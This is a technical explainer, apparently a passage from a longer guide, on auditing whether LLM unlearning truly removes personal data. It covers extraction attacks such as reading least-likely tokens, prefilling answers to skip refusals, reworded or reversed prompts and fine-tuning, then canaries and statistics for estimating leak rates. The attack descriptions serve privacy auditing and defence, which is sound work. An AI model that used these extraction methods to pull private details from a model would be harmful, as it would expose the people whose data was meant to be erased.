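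### Reading the probabilities instead of the text

*PrivUn*'s most successful attack changes the model, whereas *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes an audit that leaves the weights unchanged and looks for answers that unlearning has made less likely but not erased. The researchers invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned DeepSeek 7B on 6,400 questions and answers about these people until it reproduced every answer exactly, then applied five unlearning methods to a small part of the data.

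The auditor knows the question and the start of the answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is", but not the postcode. Canadian postcodes alternate between letters and digits, so at each step the auditor considers only tokens of the right type and picks the least likely one. This works because gradient ascent pushes the right answer towards the bottom of the model's ranking of tokens instead of removing it.

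One variant of gradient ascent, which also tries to keep the model's other answers unchanged, seemed to have erased the postcodes completely, but the auditor recovered up to 97% of the characters in them. This figure comes from only 20 questions about five people, but random guessing would match only about 7% of the characters, and the same procedure recovered nothing extra from a model retrained without the five postcodes.

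A method that taught the model to say "I don't know" was even easier to undo for birth years. The auditor supplied the start of the answer to skip the refusal, then took the most likely digits. The average error fell from 0.82 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means an error of 20 years or more. NPO was harder to undo, although searching through many candidate postcodes came closer to the right ones than random guessing. Storing the weights with less precision, which can bring back unlearned general knowledge, recovered little personal data by itself.

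The attack works only with access to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which a chat window does not show. The auditor must also know roughly how the unlearning worked, because taking the least likely characters gives nonsense if the model has only learned to refuse. The researchers made the model memorise the profiles in 30 passes, so real data that it saw once or twice might leave a weaker trace.

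### What a detector would make of the same answers

Taylor Zimmerman's fictitious postcode is N5J2E7. When asked about it, the gradient-ascent model produced a string of digits beginning 7766667888, which a detector might flag as a phone number or ignore as noise. The NPO model produced J2M1N4, a plausible but wrong postcode that a detector would probably flag. The model that had learned to refuse responded that it wasn't familiar with the topic, which left nothing to flag. Yet the auditor recovered the whole postcode from the gradient-ascent model and all but the last character from the refusing model, but only one matching character from the NPO model, whose answer was the most likely to be flagged.

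So a tool that reads only text can rank these models in the wrong order. Better recall would not help, because the secrets are not in the text, and neither would the Rogan-Gladen correction or a second detector. A count of zero shows at most that the model did not print recognisable personal data in response to the auditor's prompts. A detector can still help to read the output of an attack, but only after the attack has brought the data into the text.

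### Reworded and reversed questions

Anyone with a chat window can try to attack an unlearned model by changing the question. *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models* (Parii, van Osch and Sun, 2025) introduces UnlearnPII, a benchmark built from 225 invented people and 16 types of personal data. For each item, it includes a direct question and five other wordings. It also includes prompts that use one detail about a person to ask for another, and reversed questions that, for instance, give a phone number and ask for the name. The table gives the share of prompts for which Llama 3.1 8B revealed the correct item after unlearning.

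| Model | Direct | Reworded | From another detail | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| DPO, protecting other answers | 25.0% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 27.5% |
| Gradient ascent, with retain data | 13.7% | 18.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| PERMU | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| PERMUtok | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 4.5% |

The DPO model gave three times as many correct answers to reworded questions as to the original ones, presumably because it had learned to refuse particular wordings. But on the older Llama 2 7B, the same method leaked 60.8% of the items with either kind of question. PERMU, which trains the model to answer as if it did not recognise the person's name, looks better than the reference on direct questions but leaks eight times as much on reversed ones. Parii and colleagues developed both PERMUtok, a variant of PERMU, and the benchmark on which it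 does well.

The reference model leaks a little because some items, such as usernames built from people's names, are easy to guess. After unlearning with PERMUtok, most types of personal data leaked in 0% of prompts, but occupations still leaked in 9%, diseases in 6.7% and treatments in 6.2%. Many detectors have no label for these three types. In one test, PERMUtok's model answered a question about a bank transaction with an invented date and amount, which a detector could count as a leak.

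Parii and colleagues counted only exact matches because looser matching raised too many false alarms. The table may therefore omit disguised leaks that the attack produced.

### Medical terms and what the attacker already knows

In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi and colleagues score leaks by the weighted share of a forgotten patient's medical terms that reappear in the model's answers. When the task was to forget a random 5% of patients, three of the four unlearning methods had leak scores of about 14% on factual questions and 25% on questions that required reasoning. The fourth scored about 1%, but 64% of its factual answers were pure repetition.

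The higher scores do not measure how much the model remembered about each patient. Some of the terms come from the question, so a model can score by restating it, and any medical model will mention chemotherapy when asked about a tumour. Davoudi and colleagues compare their results with the fine-tuned model, not with one that never saw the patients, so the share due to ordinary medical knowledge is unknown. They did hold back two questions per patient from both training and unlearning. For two methods, RMU and SimNPO, forgetting on these questions stayed low and close to the original model's level.

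A lower score can also come from lost medical knowledge. As the number of cancer patients to be forgotten rose from 441 to 2,205, RMU's score on reasoning questions fell from 24.6% to 12.7%, but its usefulness on questions about the remaining cancer patients also fell, from about 0.83 to 0.37 out of 1. The model was losing its knowledge of cancer along with its knowledge of the patients, and a detector of medical terms would have recorded only the improvement in forgetting.

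Ronaghi and colleagues separated memory from medical knowledge better, although their model had not been through unlearning. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not, and varied how much the attacker knew. With only public details such as age, occupation and marital status, the attacker ranked the two groups' diagnoses equally well, so the model was revealing nothing from its training. Adding a name and a medication list made little difference. With the appointment details that a billing clerk might know, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data.

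The AUROC for abortion is 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for patients outside the training data. For HIV it is 0.82, compared with 0.50. These figures cover only generated notes that mention the diagnosis, on average about a third of the notes for each condition. The attack therefore reveals less about a patient picked at random than the 0.91 suggests.

The comparison shows how much the result of an unlearning audit depends on the choice of prompt. Even before any unlearning, the hospital would find almost no sign of individual patients if it tested this model with anonymous prompts, but an attacker with an appointment reminder would find more.

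### Harmless training that brings data back

A model that passes an audit may not stay safe, because developers often train models further. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether harmless training can make memorized data easier to extract. They used GRPO to reward three chat models for correct answers to 1,052 factual questions, none involving email addresses. Before and after training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees. They had excluded every address that followed a common pattern, such as first name, dot, last name.

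The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 31 of the 200 addresses (15.5%) before the training and 74 (37.0%) afterwards. Qwen3.5-397B went from 10 to 27, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 1 to 10. When asked simply for any Enron addresses, DeepSeek listed 83 real ones, up from 50, and the share of its answers that were real stayed at 82%. It refused no less often than before. The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses used as a check on guessing.

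That check is weaker than it looks because the invented addresses combined a few letters with random two-digit numbers, which are harder to guess than a real address based on a nickname. The results also come from the training checkpoint with the highest recovery rate, which makes the increase look somewhat larger. The "harmless facts" used in training were also closer to personal data than the phrase suggests, since one sample question asks for a named person's birthday. Training may have rewarded the models for recalling details about individuals in general, though it could not have taught them addresses it did not contain.

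A model can regain personal data that it forgot during ordinary training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* reports that as GPT-2 XL trained on new text, it lost the ability to produce some email addresses and later regained it. The researchers also found 177 addresses that became extractable only some time after the model had read them. When they removed later text that shared names with these addresses and repeated that stretch of training, all but 10 remained unextractable. If a model has forgotten one patient named Lindqvist, training it on notes about another might therefore bring back the first patient's details. GPT-2 XL had not been through unlearning, though, so the experiment doesn't show that later training would undo unlearning.

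### Whether fine-tuning reveals memories or teaches answers

*PrivUn*'s fine-tuning attack trains the model on 50 examples of personal data, but these cannot have directly supplied most of the answers. The published percentages suggest a forget set of about 4,100 items, so the examples could have revealed little more than 1% of them. The examples could also have taught the model a pattern, but the reference model had the same chance to learn it and reached only 13.14%.

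The objection is stronger against the choice of reference model. *PrivUn*'s reference was never trained on any of the Enron data. If a hospital's model has to unlearn a fifth of the patients, the right reference is a model trained on the other four-fifths. Such a model would have learned the hospital's phone extensions, or in Enron's case the company's address formats, and might guess many more than 13% of the missing items after fine-tuning. Some of the 41-point gap between gradient ascent and the reference may therefore come from knowledge that the model was allowed to keep. TOFU's birth dates are harder to guess from a format. There, the reference produced 2.13% of the items after fine-tuning, while the model unlearned with gradient ascent produced 26.19% of the known items and 8.82% of the unknown ones, so some memorized data probably survived unlearning.

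The objection doesn't apply to the postcode audit, which involves no further training. It largely doesn't apply to Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment either, because their training data contained no addresses. Neither result gives a rate that would apply to a hospital, but together they make it hard to argue that recovered data always comes from the attack itself.

Another objection is that most outsiders can neither fine-tune the hospital's model nor read its token probabilities. Some of *PrivUn*'s results are reassuring about attackers who can only type prompts. Few-shot prompts recovered 0.49% of the items after gradient ascent and 0.24% after NPO, both less than they recovered from the reference model. DPO failed against the same attack, which recovered 30.61%.

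How much this matters depends on what the hospital wants to claim. If it claims only that users of its chat service cannot obtain the erased data, the relevant tests are those with varied and well-informed prompts. If it claims that the data is no longer in the model, attacks on the weights are relevant too. Access can also change after the audit, for example if the hospital publishes the model or fine-tunes it on new notes.

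## How to build a stronger leakage audit

An audit needs a stated claim to test, so the hospital should write one down before anyone sees a result. For the discharge-note model, the claim could be that an attacker who can only type prompts, and who knows a forgotten patient's name and appointment dates, will get identifying details from that patient's notes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. This specifies whose data the audit covers, what the attacker can do and what rate of leakage counts as failure. Writing the claim down first takes almost no effort and prevents the hospital from picking its most flattering test afterwards.

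The claim should also include a limit on the leakage rate for the worst-affected patient, because the overall rate can be low even when one patient's data leaks often. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 answers about each of 100 forgotten patients, and 100 of the 100,000 answers leak personal data. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, but if all 100 leaks are about Mrs Lindqvist, the rate for her is 1 in 10.

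*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates two further claims. The privacy claim is that no one can tell that a record was once in the training data, and the efficacy claim is that the record's influence is gone from the model. The hospital's claim about typed prompts covers neither, so an audit of it should not be reported as proof of either.

### Matching output against the listed secrets

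If the hospital has a list of the secrets, it should start with known-secret matching, which means searching the model's outputs for the items on that list. This avoids the problems of a detector missing real secrets or flagging invented patients. The main drawback is the work of compiling the list and deciding what counts as a match.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, give a good rule for partial matches. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and compared the next ten with the true ones, allowing up to five edits (insertions, deletions or replacements). Because a model can get close by guessing, they did the same with an equal number of similar texts that it had never seen, and calculated

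lift = training texts completed within d edits − unseen texts completed within d edits.

"Lindkvist" is one edit from "Lindqvist" and probably means the same patient, but "Lundqvist" is also one edit away and is a different surname. An audit that accepts names within one edit will therefore count some chance matches, which it can estimate by testing patients whose notes the model never saw. If the unlearned model gives a name within one edit for 40 of 300 forgotten patients and 25 of 300 unseen patients, the lift is 15 patients. Phone numbers need a stricter rule because changing one digit gives somebody else's number.

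For longer answers, Chen and colleagues find the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the true answer and the model's, then divide its length by that of the true answer. This score tolerates extra words but ignores meaning. If the true answer is "Parkinson's disease, stable", then "stable Parkinson's disease" scores only two thirds, while "no Parkinson's disease, stable" scores 1. To catch rewordings, the auditor needs a person or an LLM to compare the output with the secret. If an LLM does it, people should check samples of both its matches and its rejections.

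### Planting canaries before training

The list will still lack any secret that nobody noticed in the notes. Canaries avoid this problem because the auditor invents them. The auditor writes notes about fictional patients, adds the notes to the training data and later tries to extract the patients' details from the model.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure that can reveal a memorised canary even if the model never prints it. The auditor lists every value that the secret could have had, asks the model how probable it finds each one, and ranks them from most to least probable. Then

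exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

If a canary's secret is the last four digits of a phone number, there are 10,000 possible values. The true value has an exposure of 13.3, the maximum, if it ranks first, and 2 if it ranks 2,500th. If the model retains no information about the canary, every rank is equally likely, and the median exposure is 1.

In one test, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the true one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up. But the most likely digit after "is" was 0, so if a user had let the model complete the sentence, the number would not have appeared in the output for a detector to find.

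They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries. Those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, which ranks them in the top thousandth of possible values but is still far too low for them to be recovered.

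For an unlearning audit, the hospital needs three groups of canaries: one it plants and later unlearns, one it plants and keeps, and one it never plants. If unlearning worked, the unlearned canaries should look like those never planted. Very low exposure is also a warning sign. If the true digits of nearly all the unlearned canaries rank around 9,900th out of 10,000, the model has learned to avoid them, and an attacker could exploit that, as the auditor did with the invented postcodes.

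Canaries can also measure whether forgetting spreads to secrets that the steering detector misses. The hospital could write some canaries plainly and others with initials, misspellings or local abbreviations, and let the detector choose the forget set as usual. Comparing the canaries it caught with those it missed would estimate g, the share of missed secrets that disappear along with the targeted ones.

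The hospital has to do all this before training. If it has already trained its model, it must train another. Carlini and colleagues describe training a separate test model with the same settings. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to plant canaries in the model that will be deployed, so that the result applies to that model and no second training run is needed. The canaries displace some real data. Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 canaries ten times each, which replaced 6.4% of their training set, though they note that a production model could use fewer.

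### How the choice of canaries changes the reading

Carlini and colleagues found that the exact format of a canary made little difference. OpenAI researchers have since found that other choices matter a great deal. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and answers, with a secret code in each canary's answer. They also included the code in the input in some runs and blanked it out in others. They tested whether the model could produce the code when the input did not contain it.

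In a task of sorting bank customers' questions, canaries with a hidden code reached the maximum median exposure of 13.3 after 16 appearances. When the input contained the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the input without memorizing it.

If the hospital's model turns a clinician's notes into a discharge letter, the patient's phone number may appear in both, so a canary with the number only in the letter would exaggerate the risk. If the model instead learns to continue notes, it has to predict the number from the surrounding text, so canaries that let it copy the number would understate the risk.

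The timing of canaries in training also affects their exposure. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 when they came early and 13.3 when they came late. When the learning rate declined over time, as it often does, early canaries had the higher median exposure, at 8.8 compared with 1.3 for late ones.

A canary's exposure can depend on the other canaries in the training data. In a model that reads screenshots, the median exposure of canaries that appeared once rose from 4.1 to 7.0 when the training data also included canaries that appeared eight or 16 times. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that canaries can also interfere with each other and weaken an audit, and that audits based on a single training run remain less powerful than those that use several.

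The hospital should measure exposure before and after unlearning. If the original model never memorised the canaries, a low reading afterwards doesn't show whether the unlearning worked. The hospital should also vary where the canaries appear in training and how often they repeat, because real patients have anywhere from one visit to dozens.

How strange the canaries should be depends on what the audit is testing. Carlini and colleagues recommend unusual text for estimating worst-case leakage and ordinary text for estimating more typical leakage. Mitchell and colleagues had an LLM write canaries with varying amounts of randomness. The stranger ones were best for testing whether a text had been in the training data, and moderately strange ones were best for testing whether the model could complete the text.

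### Comparing with models that never saw the data

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) show why an audit may need many retrained reference models and why an average over all records is not enough.

Most tests of unlearning apply one rule to every record, such as classing a text as training data if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Hayes and colleagues therefore test each record separately. They train many models with the record and then unlearn it, and train others without it. They measure the probability each model assigns to the record and fit a normal curve to the values in each group. They then guess which group the audited model belongs to by checking which curve better fits its value. If unlearning worked perfectly, the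 curves would coincide and the guess would be right half the time.

For the two best unlearning methods on image classifiers, the record-by-record test beat guessing by two to three times as much as a standard test did. The standard test was right less than 55% of the time, which made unlearning look close to successful. The record-by-record test also showed that unlearning had made some forgotten images easier to identify. With one method, nearly 70% of the images that were supposed to stay in the model also became easier to identify, so an audit should test the records of patients who never asked for erasure too.

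The team repeated the test on PaLM 2, a Google language model, after fine-tuning it on 1,000 general examples and 300 invented ones. A hundred of the invented examples revealed personal details, such as Jane Doe's salary. The record-by-record test identified these with at least 80% accuracy throughout unlearning. Random strings were harder to identify after two passes of unlearning but easy again after ten, because the model was by then assigning them unnaturally low probabilities.

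This test takes a lot of compute. The image experiment used 256 trained models and 10,240 unlearned versions of them. For PaLM 2, the team used only 20 models trained on the invented examples, 20 trained without them and 20 unlearned versions for each combination of method and data type. Relying on a single reference model is risky because chance affects the result. When the team trained and unlearned 100 models that differed only in the order of their data, the test got one forgotten image wrong in ten of them, classifying it as never seen.

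The hospital can probably train a handful of reference models, since it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. If even that takes too much computation, it can run the whole procedure on a smaller model, which may reveal a serious fault but will not give the right leak rate for the large one. Comparing against the unplanted canaries takes less computation still, but it only shows what the model does with invented patients. Hayes and colleagues found that the standard test ranked unlearning methods in much the same order as the stronger one, so a hospital could use the standard test to choose a method and save the stronger one for the final audit.

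### What changes inside the model can add

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure where unlearning has changed a model. Before and after unlearning, they calculate how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions on a set of texts, and they report the difference as a percentage. They use three sets of texts: the material to forget, closely related material to keep, and general text.

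They sort the results into four classes. In the first, hardly anything changed. In the second, the material to be forgotten changed more than its neighbours. In the third, the neighbours changed at least as much as that material, and in the fourth, general text changed about as much. The table shows an example of each from a test that tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from Llama 3.1 8B.

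| Method | Material to forget | Related material | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | Almost no change |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Mostly the target |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | Neighbours at least as much |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | Whole model |

The boundaries between the classes are somewhat uncertain. RMU's confidence intervals for the target and the related material overlap, so its place in the second class could be due to chance. Across the 12 methods, changes in the weights were also essentially uncorrelated with changes in behaviour. For example, DPO altered the model much more on related material than on the target, but its accuracy fell by only 6.6% on related questions, compared with 9.3% on the target.

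TRIAGE was more useful for interpreting a failed attack. When the researchers briefly retrained the models, the RMU model's accuracy on the forgotten questions rose by 27 percentage points, while the gradient-ascent model recovered almost nothing. The internal measurements showed that gradient ascent had damaged the whole model. Without them, an auditor might have concluded that it had erased the knowledge more thoroughly than RMU.

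The hospital could use its remaining patients' notes as the related material. TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, is closer to the hospital's problem than hazardous knowledge is, but most methods produced almost no measurable change on it. Ataee and Triantafillou note that removing a small amount of fine-tuned data may need very little change, so a reading near zero could mean either success or failure. For the hospital, TRIAGE is better at detecting damage than at confirming that patients' data is gone.

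### Reading the text that the detector did not flag

For open-ended output, the hospital still needs a held-out detector, chosen before training starts. That detector also misses some kinds of personal data, so people have to read some of the text it marked as clean. They should read output from the unlearned model itself, since the detector's recall may have changed.

Suppose they read 3,000 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find no leaks. If the true share of leaking outputs is u, the chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − u)ⁿ. The largest u that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

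u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for the upper limit on the rate of a side effect when nobody in a medical trial has it. The approximation, 3/n at 95% confidence, is known as the rule of three. It also applies to an audit that reads n randomly chosen unflagged outputs and finds no leaks. If n is 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, so up to 100 of 100,000 unflagged outputs could leak. Lowering the limit to ten outputs would mean reading 30,000. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true number may well be zero.

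The rule applies to the collection from which the reviewers drew their sample. If the hospital also wants to draw conclusions about other prompts, the number of different prompts it used matters. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem, because many children in its three trials were treated several times. No child had a side effect, so the researchers could not measure how strongly the results of repeated treatments of the same child were correlated. Instead, they calculated the limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

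If the 3,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 300 prompts, the standard adjustment is

effective sample size = 3,000 / (1 + 9 × correlation).

If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 outputs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper limit on the leakage rate rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. With a correlation of 1, the limit is 1%. Using more prompts with fewer answers each lowers the limit without adding reading time.

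Reviewers also miss some leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch 81% of leaks, the average for single clinicians in Neamatullah and colleagues' test, the limit of 0.1% rises to 0.12% (0.1 / 0.81).

### A worked example

Suppose the auditor now collects 1,000 answers about each of the 100 forgotten patients, using prompts that contain the information an attacker may have under the claim. The detector used to guide the unlearning flags none of the 100,000 answers, while the held-out detector flags 4,000.

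Reading answers at random would be inefficient because only about one in 25 would be flagged. The auditor therefore uses stratified sampling, taking separate random samples of flagged and unflagged answers. Reviewers with access to the records read 500 flagged answers and 3,000 unflagged ones, which takes about 117 hours at two minutes each.

| Group | Answers | Read | Leaks found | Estimated leaks |
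|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 500 | 100 | 800 |
| Unflagged | 96,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 192 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,500 | 106 | 992 |

The estimate for each group is its size times the share of leaks in the sample. Its standard error is

group size × √(share × (1 − share) / number read),

which is 72 for the flagged answers and 78 for the unflagged ones. Together they give √(72² + 78²) = 106, and a 95% interval of 992 ± 208, or 784 to 1,200. The six leaks among the unflagged answers are really too few for this formula, and a more exact method would put the upper end at about 1,260.

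The result already accounts for false alarms and misses, so it does not need a Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates from another model. It also gives the held-out detector's recall on this output, 800 / 992, or about 81%. Because the estimate of missed leaks depends on six cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 66% to 92%.

Next the auditor checks how many leaks the reviewers catch. Before the review, a colleague added 50 answers with known leaks to the pile, and the reviewers caught 45 of them, or 90%. Dividing the estimate by 0.9 raises it to about 1,102 leaks, with a margin of 231. The auditor leaves the 50 added answers out of all the other counts.

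A model can produce a common surname or a birth year by chance, so some of these matches may not be leaks. To estimate how many, the auditor runs the same prompts and review on a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten patients' notes, and gets a corrected estimate of 150 matches, with a margin of 90. Subtracting these leaves 952, with a combined margin of √(231² + 90²) = 248. The final estimate is about 950 leaks in 100,000 answers, with an interval of roughly 700 to 1,200.

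The hospital claimed fewer than 100. Its own detector found none, and the held-out detector's raw count of 4,000 was about four times too high. The interval should be somewhat wider, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the reviewers' 90% and the variation between reference models, but neither could plausibly bring the number below 100.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine label and subtract the average error that people find in a random sample:

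estimated leak rate = flagged share of all answers − (false alarms − missed leaks) / number read.

Suppose the reviewers had read 3,500 answers chosen at random from the whole collection, and found 112 false alarms and seven missed leaks. The flagged share is 4%, and the correction is (112 − 7) / 3,500, or 3%. Subtracting the correction gives an estimate of 1%, or 1,000 leaks, close to the 992 from the stratified sample (before correcting for the reviewers' misses).

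The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / number read + variance of the flags / number of machine labels).

The method helps when the detector's errors vary less than the leaks. When leaks are rare, this roughly means that errors must be less common than leaks. In this example, errors are more than three times as common as leaks, so using the detector makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone.

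A later version of the method gives the machine labels an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula. A weight of 1 is the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the detector. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) reports that choosing the weight from the data is essentially never worse than fixing it at 0 or 1. Here the best weight is about 0.2. The table shows the margins for the same 3,500 readings.

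| Method | 95% margin, in leaks |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | ± 330 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | ± 615 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.2 | ± 300 |
| Stratified sample | ± 210 |

Stratified sampling is better when the detector outputs only yes or no and raises many false alarms. Prediction-powered inference becomes more attractive if the detector gives each answer a reliable probability of containing a leak. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They assign more of the human reading to cases where the machine labels are least certain, and adjust the weights so that this does not bias the result. They also choose between cheap and expensive detectors for each case, which could help a hospital that can afford to run a large LLM on only some of its answers.

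The basic method has two conditions that an unlearning audit can easily break. The detector must not have been trained on the answers that people labelled, so the hospital cannot use the same labels both to improve the detector and to correct its count. The labelled answers must also come from the same source as the rest, so the hospital cannot use labelled answers from the original model to correct the count for the unlearned one.

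### What can still go wrong

Canaries may not behave like real patients' data. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that results for short codes may not carry over to unstructured facts about a person. A canary's phone number may be a fair stand-in for a real one, but a description such as "the only beekeeper in Holmwick" draws on much more of what the model has learned. Engineers who can see the canaries may also tune the unlearning to remove those in particular, so someone else should hold the list.

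The list of real secrets is itself a risk. To check that it has erased Mrs Lindqvist's data, the hospital has to keep a copy of that data, which conflicts with the request to erase it. The hospital could store scrambled versions called hashes, which allow exact matching without the original text. But hashes don't match misspellings or paraphrases, and with an ordinary hash anyone could recover a seven-digit phone number by trying all ten million possibilities. It would be safer to restrict access to the list and delete it on a fixed date after the audit.

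A held-out detector can become a shared one if it is used repeatedly, because unlearning methods can adapt to it. If they do, more leaks end up among the unflagged answers. The stratified estimate is still more reliable than a raw count because people read a fresh sample of those answers, so the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

Repeating the whole audit also raises the chance that a faulty model will pass by luck. If the hospital tests 20 faulty models and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The hospital should confirm any pass with new prompts and a new sample.

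If the hospital releases generated notes but not the model, each note may look clean while the collection as a whole carries traces of the training data. Mitchell and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning a second model on 100,000 generated texts and checking whether it assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to unplanted ones. It often did, and this test detected far more than an earlier one based on pairs of neighbouring tokens. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) notes that a canary for this kind of test must influence the generated text as well as be memorised. Training the second model takes extra compute, but the test needs no personal-data detector.

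Even if a model passes all these tests, the result covers only the attacks the auditor tried. Mitchell and colleagues say low measured leakage is necessary but often not sufficient for treating a model as private. They also recommend training with differential privacy when the data is sensitive.

### What the report should disclose

A reader who was not involved should be able to judge the audit from its report, which should include:

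- The exact claim, the version of the model it applies to, and the date on which the hospital fixed the claim.
- The auditor's access to the model, the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the sampling settings.
- Every detector that helped to choose data, train the model or select a checkpoint, with its version, settings and any written instructions.
- How often anyone consulted the held-out detector before the final audit, and the results of any earlier audits.
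- The rules for exact, partial and reworded matches, and who or what applied them.
- The number of canaries, their wording, how often and when they appeared in training, the learning-rate schedule, and whether the input contained the secret.
- Exposure for the unlearned, kept and unplanted canaries, before and after unlearning.
- The number of reference models, their size and the data left out of their training.
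- The number of flagged and unflagged answers, how many of each people read and how many leaks they found.
- What the reviewers could look up, and what share of the known leaks they caught.
- The estimated leak rate with its interval, separately for each type of personal data and for the worst-affected patient.
- The results of every attack on the original model, including any that failed there and so could not have detected a leak after unlearning.
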